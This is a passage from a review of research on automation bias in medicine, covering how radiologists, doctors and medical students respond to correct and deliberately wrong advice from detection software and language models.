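After 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early automation failure were almost as likely to follow the wrong advice as those who hadn't. The numbers are too small to show whether the protection had faded. If just one of the nine errors had occurred in the other group, the overall difference between the groups would no longer have been statistically significant. The longest sessions lasted only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues caution that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

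### Choosing the type, number and timing of failures

A course designer who cannot include every kind of failure might start with cases where the automation gives wrong advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a perfect aid in a similar simulation, then had it give either a wrong answer or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more, while missing advice mainly slowed people down. The 80% error rate in Berlin suggests that this ranking may not hold for an alarm that fails silently.

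Some planned failures should also be difficult to verify. Students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. If a course includes only errors that are easy to spot, trainees don't practice the checks people are most likely to cut short.

The number of failures is harder to choose. Without planned failures, a trainee may see none. A 2021 presentation published by the National Academies gives the example of an automation failure so rare, at 0.1%, that the typical user never encounters it. At that rate, a trainee who handles 200 cases has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. But if the aid fails in two of ten practice cases, as it did in Berlin, the trainee may believe that it fails that often on the ward.

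People tend to underestimate imperfect aids even without training that includes planned failures, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025). The paper also cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. If an aid fails in three or four of every ten practice cases, trainees can reasonably conclude from those cases that they should ignore it. The instructor therefore needs to tell them that the failures are planned and, if known, how often the real system is wrong.

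Some evidence suggests that errors can discourage people from using a useful system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with an AI that got 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it produced wrong. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Using a tool less when it is wrong half the time is sensible, so this result alone does not show under-reliance.

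*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports that, in a task about art, people who were more accurate when the AI misled them tended to be less accurate when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. The link was weaker among dermatologists. Some people apparently resist bad advice by resisting advice in general, and a course that tested trainees only on planted errors would give them top marks. The final test should therefore include plenty of correct advice, and the instructor should score RAIR as well as RSR.

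The Berlin results support staging a failure early in training, before trainees get into the habit of skipping checks. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, which is a reason to repeat the exercise. Some air traffic controllers already train in a similar way. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austro Control told the magazine of CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body, that "we train for failure modes, not just normal operation", and recommended ten-minute drills during operations alongside longer classroom sessions.

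Trainees also have to find out that the aid was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance on an LLM's advice within a few rounds. Such prompt feedback may be rare in everyday use, according to the paper. An instructor who plants an error knows the right answer and can reveal it within minutes. This makes the method attractive for medicine, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice.

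## Radiologists and residents reading medical images with AI

Medical images are well suited to studying how people respond to wrong advice, because researchers can choose cases in which a biopsy or later scan has established the true diagnosis. Radiologists used automated prompts long before today's AI, and one of the earliest reports of automation bias in their work came from breast screening.

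### Cancers that the software left unmarked

A breast screening reader examines mammograms, which are breast X-rays, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software of the early 2000s marked areas that might contain cancer. Its designers meant the marks to stop readers from overlooking a feature, and left readers to judge what it was.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how readers' decisions were affected when the software's marks were wrong or missing. They assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers examined the set with the software's marks. These readers recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same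 mammograms without the marks.

| What the software did | Cancers recalled by readers without marks | Cancers recalled by readers with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 46% | 21% |

Some of these cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram. Six experienced readers looked at them again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to classify six of the 30 as probably undetectable. When those six were excluded, readers without marks recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers and readers with marks recalled 33%.

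The software may not account for the whole gap, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers without marks also recalled slightly more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and slightly more healthy women (14% compared with 10%). Either difference could be due to chance, but together they suggest that this group was somewhat more willing to recall anyone. That would not easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for marked ones.

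The readers had some reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. All the readers who saw the software's marks had taken part in an earlier trial of it, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers that the odds had changed. Four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

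Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that missing marks can mislead even readers who distrust the software. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. If the software prompts some extra recalls, a reader may compensate by demanding stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose images have no marks. Examining many false marks also leaves less time for the rest of the image. Telling readers to be more sceptical would not address either cause.

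Readers may also search an image less thoroughly when the AI leaves it unmarked, and eye-tracking with newer AI gives some direct evidence of this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at those cases, much as the air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked less often at their radar.

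The average results of the earlier trial, which had 50 readers, did not reveal this problem. Overall, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* says that a later analysis of the same data found both helpful and harmful effects, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

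### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

Newer systems can suggest a diagnosis as well as mark an area. For mammograms, the suggestion is often a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale on which 1 means normal and 5 means very likely cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with BI-RADS suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

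When the AI's suggested category was correct, radiologists chose it about 80% of the time, regardless of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for the most experienced.

Every reader saw ten correct suggestions in the opening set before the AI's first error. In Health Imaging, Dratsch's team warned that radiologists who come to trust an AI could "stop critically engaging" with its results. The opening set may have built in a few minutes the kind of trust that weeks with a good system might build. But because every reader saw it, the experiment cannot show how much it contributed. The first-failure effect seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since readers faced 12 errors rather than one. In Berlin, too, no more students were misled after 20 correct diagnoses in a row than after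 5.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. All 50 readings came with a suggestion, so the 79.7% includes the help readers got from correct ones. In a later study, residents reading without AI chose the same category as experts 46.6% of the time. If the inexperienced readers were about that accurate on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different readers and images, but many of the errors might have occurred without AI.

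The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms, which limits what the experiment can show about a system good enough for a hospital to buy. At the accuracy rates above, an inexperienced reader would get about 25 of the 40 right. One of the most experienced would get about 28, as would someone who accepted every suggestion. If only two of the 40 suggestions were wrong and readers behaved the same way, those two readers would get about 31 and 32 right, so experience would make much less difference. But readers might check less if errors were rarer, and miss a larger share of them. A real system's errors could also be easier or harder to recognise than the planted ones.

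Results from actual screening are more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and there was no sign that more cancers surfaced between screenings. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from AI comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a programme can find more cancers overall even if its readers seldom catch the AI's mistakes. The trial counted results across all women, while Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

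Less experienced readers were more biased by the AI when it suggested too high a category. Inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2. A reader can check a suggestion that is too high by looking for the suspicious feature, but she has no such starting point when a cancer is unmarked. The readers who missed unmarked cancers in the 2004 study all worked in breast screening.

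### Residents who change their confidence or their plan

Neither of these experiments recorded a first answer, so they cannot show when or why readers changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. The residents first read 112 examinations without AI, giving each breast a BI-RADS category and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later, they saw the images again with their first answers and the output of a commercial AI system.

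Across 2,230 readings, the residents changed the category 216 times and changed only their confidence 325 times. For each change, they chose one of three reasons:

| Reason | Changed the category | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 37% | 6% |
| Trusted the AI over their first judgement | 32% | 83% |
| Other or unclear | 31% | 11% |

Changing a category because the AI pointed out a missed feature was about as common as changing it out of greater trust in the AI than in oneself. A resident can check a missed feature herself, but if she simply defers to the AI, she has no new evidence about the breast beyond its assessment. Of the 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the category that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved further away.

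Confidence rose much more than accuracy. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The AI helped with the most serious cases. Among breasts that the experts had placed in category 4 or 5, the share that residents also placed there rose from 72% to 82%, with no increase in false alarms. But a resident who sticks with a wrong category and becomes surer of it may be less likely to ask a senior doctor about it. RAIR and RSR would not reflect her increased confidence, because her answer is the same.

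The 83% figure is less alarming than it looks. Residents could not select "the AI agreed with me", so those reassured by agreement had to choose between "trust" and "other". Feeling more confident when a second reader agrees is reasonable. Also, no resident reread the images without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing them twice.

Deferring to this AI was also sometimes questionable because it analysed only two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents had both these and tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. A resident who abandoned a judgement based on those slices was deferring to an AI that had less information than she did. Lange's exception for evidence that the AI did not consider would apply to her.

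A resident can also reach the right diagnosis and still let the AI influence the patient's care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) measured diagnosis and care decisions separately. Twenty residents read written descriptions of 15 fictional patients' breast images, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and then chose annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy.

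When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents still gave the right category in 93 of 150 evaluations. But in 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they chose the management that matched the AI's wrong estimate. For example, a resident might correctly rate a mass as suspicious, see an AI estimate of 15% cancer risk, and order a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy.

A measure that checks only the diagnosis would count all 18 as successes, because the resident chose the right category despite the AI's wrong estimate. But the patient would still get the wrong care. Each BI-RADS category comes with a recommended course of action, so a supervisor can catch some of these cases without knowing the true diagnosis, for example when a report calls a mass suspicious but recommends routine screening.

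The residents gave no answer before seeing the estimate, so the 18 may include some who would have chosen the wrong management anyway. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also state that the reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but this does not fit their totals. Residents chose the right management 101 times when the estimate was wrong. At most 75 of those can have had the right category, so at least 26 (17%) had the wrong one. The data therefore show that residents can get either the diagnosis or the management right while getting the other wrong, but not that management is more vulnerable.

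Nearly all the drop in accuracy with wrong estimates occurred among junior residents. Those in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was suitable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For patients with cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

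The junior residents seemed to notice that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was suitable and 3 when it was wrong, while the senior residents' median confidence dropped from 5 to 1. The junior residents' lower confidence did not keep the wrong estimates from affecting their decisions. Similarly, the nurses and physicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues gave lower trust ratings to wrong advice but still accepted half of it.

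The format may explain why the wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents. They read written descriptions of the findings, so they only had to work out what the findings meant. The wrong estimates also differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easier to doubt. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists had to find and interpret the features on real mammograms, and they chose the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

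### Medical students and doctors diagnosing ear infections

The same person can follow too much wrong advice and reject too much right advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) can show both because it recorded participants' first answers and planted errors in the advice. The 259 participants, all recruited in Sweden, included medical students, doctors training in general practice and qualified general practitioners. They looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums and decided whether each was normal, had fluid behind it or had an acute infection, the diagnosis that matters most for the decision to prescribe antibiotics.

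Participants went through the photographs once without advice and then again, in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities from a fictitious AI. The AI's top choice was right for 18 of the 21 photographs (86%). Participants did not know that the AI was fictitious or how accurate it was.

Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Participants accepted the AI's correction in 784 of 1,530 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 51%, and rejected its error in 148 of 322, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 46%. These figures are approximate, because the full set of counts gives a final accuracy of 70%, not 75%.

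Hedman and colleagues report the two ratios of the dominance view by experience, where lower is better. The ratios also give rough values for RSR and RAIR:

| Group | Automation-bias ratio | Aversion ratio | Approximate RSR | Approximate RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 | 42% | 48% |
| Doctors with up to 5 years' experience | 1.2 | 1.0 | 45% | 50% |
| Doctors with 6–10 years' experience | 1.1 | 0.75 | 48% | 57% |
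| Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 0.9 | 0.68 | 53% | 60% |

Medical students were the most likely to follow the AI's wrong advice and also the most likely to reject its correct advice. They needed practice reading eardrum images more than a warning to trust the AI less. Without that practice, they would have done better to accept all of the AI's advice, since it scored 86% alone and the students scored 74% with its help.

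The paper concludes that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", but its results contradict this. On the three photographs with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 56% without the AI to 36% with it. The students' accuracy fell by about as much, from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors still scored higher than the students with the AI, mainly because they had started higher. Three photographs are also a small sample, and all groups found them harder than the others even before seeing the AI's answer.

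### What experience protects against

Experience can also make people less willing to take good advice. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, whose RAIR was only 10%, had an average of 15 years' experience in the field. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and they were right only about 64% of the time themselves. Those with more experience trusted the AI slightly less and therefore relied on it slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. In the eardrum study, by contrast, more experienced doctors were better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

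The dermatologists' RAIR probably understates how much the AI swayed them. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and an answer for a malignant lesion counted as right only above 60. A dermatologist who started at 20, saw the AI's answer of 80 and changed to 55 would have moved more than halfway towards the AI but still counted as rejecting its advice. The dermatologists also revised an answer they had just given, while participants in the eardrum study started each photograph afresh, so the two RAIR figures are not directly comparable.

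Junior doctors often have the most to gain from correct advice. A meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, cited by Küper and colleagues, found that AI helped clinicians at every level but helped the least experienced most. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists came within 3 points of the most experienced when the AI's suggestions were right, but were 26 points behind when the suggestions were wrong.

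Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, found a similar pattern among 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye. The doctors checked 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air leaked into the space around a lung), then saw the output of an AI that was right every time. The share of cases in which they would order a CT scan rose by 25 percentage points among recent graduates and by 13 to 14 points among more experienced doctors. Most of the increase was in patients who had a pneumothorax.

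This study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The doctors first reported whether they saw a pneumothorax and then, after seeing the AI's output, whether they would order a scan. The two answers contradicted each other in 30% of cases, and excluding those cases reduces the overall rise from 18.6 points to 5.1. Because the AI never erred, the study also cannot show whether recent graduates recognised good advice or would have followed any advice. The AI influenced specialists as well as junior doctors. When the pneumothorax was hard to see, specialists increased their scan orders more than any other group, from 12.5% to 55.1% of cases.

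Junior doctors do not benefit more from AI in every study. Dermatologists with five years' experience or less gained 0.7 points from the AI, while more experienced dermatologists gained 1.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the eardrum study, correct advice raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points in every group. Students gained the least, and they did not use about half of the correct advice, which limited how much it could help them.

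Overall, experience protects readers best when they can check the AI's wrong suggestion against something they know how to recognise, such as a benign lump that the AI calls suspicious. The relevant experience is probably practice with that kind of image rather than years since qualifying. The residents who resisted wrong risk estimates had all completed a breast imaging rotation, but they were also further along in their training, so we can't tell from the study which of these helped them. A supervisor deciding how closely to watch a resident should therefore consider both her year and how many mammograms she has read.

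Experience gives much less protection when the AI fails to flag a problem, and it doesn't ensure that a doctor will accept a correction. Both weaknesses matter for supervisors, who are experienced readers. If a senior radiologist checks a resident's report of a normal mammogram with the AI's unmarked image on the screen, the absence of marks may reassure them both. She is more likely to find a missed cancer if she searches the mammogram before looking at the report or the AI's output.

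## Doctors and medical students diagnosing with language models

An LLM can suggest a diagnosis, argue for it in fluent prose and answer questions about it, whereas software that marks a mammogram gives no reasons. A resident who would question an unexplained mark might therefore accept a wrong diagnosis from an LLM because it is well argued.

### Doctors who had learned to question ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues; preprint 2025, *NEJM AI* 2026) reports a trial of whether training protects doctors from an LLM's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

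Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians were offered recommendations with no inserted errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

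Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The reasoning score covered the accuracy of the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the recommended next steps. The researchers also counted how often the diagnosing physician's first choice was correct.

| Measure | No inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
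|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both groups received AI advice, sound in one and partly wrong in the other, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. Some summaries suggest that one group worked without AI. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, for example, Patel describes the gap as "a 14-percentage-point reduction from AI exposure". The trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have reduced the errors without eliminating them, as Skitka's briefing did for students in the flight simulator.

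The averages understate the effect of the wrong advice because they include three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group chose the right top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, 29 points below the first group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those participants, their accuracy on the cases with wrong advice fell by roughly 40 points. This is a rough estimate, since physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT may have already found the cases harder.

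### Would a colleague's mistake have misled them too?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source can mislead a doctor, so the trial's result does not necessarily show automation bias. A resident who reads "heart attack" in another doctor's referral letter might also stop looking for a torn aorta. The trial attributed all the inserted errors to ChatGPT, so its results fit either explanation.

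To decide between these two explanations, researchers could give doctors the same wrong advice, telling half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a human colleague. If the advice did more harm when attributed to an AI, the extra harm would come from how doctors treat machines. If the harm were equal, the doctors would be deferring to advice regardless of its source.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Do as AI say*, before ChatGPT existed. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who regularly read chest X-rays but have less practice than radiologists. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an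 experienced radiologist.

Inaccurate advice substantially lowered accuracy in both groups of doctors, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate, as did 28% of the radiologists. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but inaccurate advice still lowered their accuracy.

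These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but they don't settle the question for LLMs. Each doctor saw only two pieces of inaccurate advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. The advice was also short, concerned an image, and left doctors no way to ask follow-up questions. The AI label did have an effect in Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment on cooperating with strangers, but that task required no medical knowledge. A decisive experiment would present an LLM's full written argument under both labels.

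Even if the labels proved equally harmful, a doctor who let ChatGPT's answer replace her own search for evidence would still fit the usual definition of automation bias, whether or not she would treat a colleague's answer the same way. But the remedy would change, because a course on the weaknesses of LLMs would address only part of a general habit of deference. Residents would also need practice checking diagnoses suggested by senior doctors. To identify the habit, a trial would have to record which findings the doctors examined, as the Berlin experiments with a simulated spacecraft did.

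### Students who follow a wrong explanation

Students have less knowledge to set against a mistake. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, a second had correct AI-generated explanations and a third had misleading ones, which often built a wrong conclusion on accurate premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results:

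| Measure | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of errors that matched the wrong option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students given misleading explanations chose the wrong answer the explanation promoted about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% of answers they got wrong), compared with about 20% when they had no explanation. The share of students choosing it ranged from 42% on questions with the least persuasive explanations to 82% on those with the most persuasive.

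Misleading explanations raised the share of students choosing the promoted answer by 44 points, while correct ones of similar length and format raised the share choosing the right answer by 2, which was not a significant gain. If students were simply following whatever they read, the two effects should have been closer. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to an option less plainly. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that wrong explanations mislead beginners than that correct ones fail to help them.

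The questions were also very hard for these students. Those without explanations scored 21% on five-option questions, where guessing would score 20%. The students had almost no knowledge to check an explanation against, and Fok and Weld would expect verification to fail in that case.

Confidence rose by about half a point with either kind of explanation. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Students who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases, so neither they nor a supervisor could have used their confidence to identify their errors.

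Other students have gained from LLMs. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. This result meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, which few experiments have met. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that supervision and active work on a case may explain why Teng's results look so much worse than those of a 12-month survey of students on the wards.

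### A classroom exercise with second-year students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

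Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done worst before using the AI improved most. Some of that pattern would appear without the AI, because a student with a poor first ranking has more room to improve and may have made a careless mistake. The study also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, so some of the 65 might have improved just by thinking again.

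Students whose accuracy changed, whether it improved or worsened, rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they consider consistent with automation bias. But the students were asked how much the AI had influenced them, and those whose rankings it had changed were right to answer "a lot". A student can know that the AI changed her mind without knowing whether the change was for the better. Supervisors can therefore usefully ask "Did the AI change your ranking?" to find the cases worth discussing, including those where the student was misled.

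Students don't always defer to an LLM. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis only about 15% of the time. Half of them had seen ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes, but the warning made no difference.

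Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students gave the AI's advice too little weight. However, the researchers had deliberately made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so keeping the first answer was defensible. Unlike Teng's students, these students had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they were further along in their training. Still, the result suggests that a general disclaimer does little for students who are already sceptical. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more active warning with 72 physicians.

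### Reasons that persuade whether or not they are right

Teng's students saw either an explanation or nothing, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its answer. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in an experiment with 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth year. The students chose drugs for 15 written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which had been right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. All the students saw its recommendations, and half also saw its reasons.

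The students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs before and after they saw the advice. This recorded which drug they favoured most and how strongly they favoured the right one.

| Average share given to the right drug after advice | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI wrong, student at first favoured the right drug | 35.7% | 21.3% |

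The recommendation itself seems to have misled students more than the reasons given for it. Students who had favoured the right drug gave it only 36% on average after a wrong recommendation without reasons. Adding reasons lowered that by another 14 points. When the AI was wrong, students who saw reasons were also more certain of their final answers than those who did not.

On average, the reasons still helped, because the AI was usually right. They added 6.3 points when it was right and cost 4.9 when it was wrong, so they would pay off for any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time:

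4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44

This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that the two effects stay the same as the AI improves. A hospital might still prefer to omit the reasons where a wrong drug could kill.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to the way an LLM produces reasons. It can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, whereas a human colleague who is unsure tends to hesitate or hedge. Someone used to talking with people may therefore take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly. Khanna and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it varied whether students saw reasons, not how fluent they were.

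Experience seems to help people judge an explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with AI. An LLM's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users can treat it as part of the evidence.

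HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that participants in the same study often found vague or generic reasons more convincing, and that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's answer with no explanation. A vague reason may convince people because it contains little that could turn out to be wrong. For example, unequal blood pressures would contradict an LLM's statement to the resident that nothing in the examination suggests a torn aorta, but not a statement that her patient's symptoms are "consistent with a heart attack".

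### References that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical LLMs now search guidelines and textbooks and cite what they find. This should make their answers easier to verify, but an accurate citation can also make a wrong answer more credible. For example, a resident can confirm that a guideline recommends a blood thinner for heart attacks, but she still has to determine whether her patient is having one.

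Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied such a system with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 written questions, saw the LLM's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' RAIR was 64% and their RSR was 65%. Both depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported the AI's answer:

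| Physician's view of the citations | Took right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the drop in RSR from 92% to 35%. That drop is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive. Physicians who had already accepted the AI's answer may then have judged its citations more generously.

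The physicians' strategy was also better than the 35% suggests. The top row covers 144 disagreements in which one side was right, and the AI was right in 121 of them, so switching when a citation seemed to support the AI was a good policy, even though it failed 15 times. The physicians lost more by rejecting answers whose citations seemed weak. The AI was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but the physicians accepted its answer in only 17 of the 50. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored about 87.5%, nearly 5 points more than the physicians did with the AI's help. But the physicians did not know how accurate the AI was, and nobody told them during the session whether their answers were right.

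Teaching physicians to distrust citations would probably have made these results worse. They needed instead to check whether the cited passage shows that the answer is correct for this patient or only discusses the same disease. A supervisor can ask a resident to point to the sentence that rules out the alternative. In the chest pain case, a guideline on heart attacks would contain no such sentence.

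### Follow-up questions and expressions of confidence

Gaube and colleagues noted in 2021 that automated advice usually lacked the back-and-forth of a conversation with a colleague. LLMs allow that exchange, so the quality of their advice depends partly on what the user asks. If a resident asks what could make a blood thinner dangerous in a patient with chest pain, the LLM may well mention a torn aorta and remind her to compare blood pressure in both arms. If she asks what dose of blood thinner to give for a heart attack, she has already assumed the diagnosis, and the answer may not mention the aorta.

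*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice more accurate or more harmful. A resident who has told an LLM that she suspects a heart attack should therefore give little weight to its agreement. She may think she has a second opinion when the response partly restates her own.

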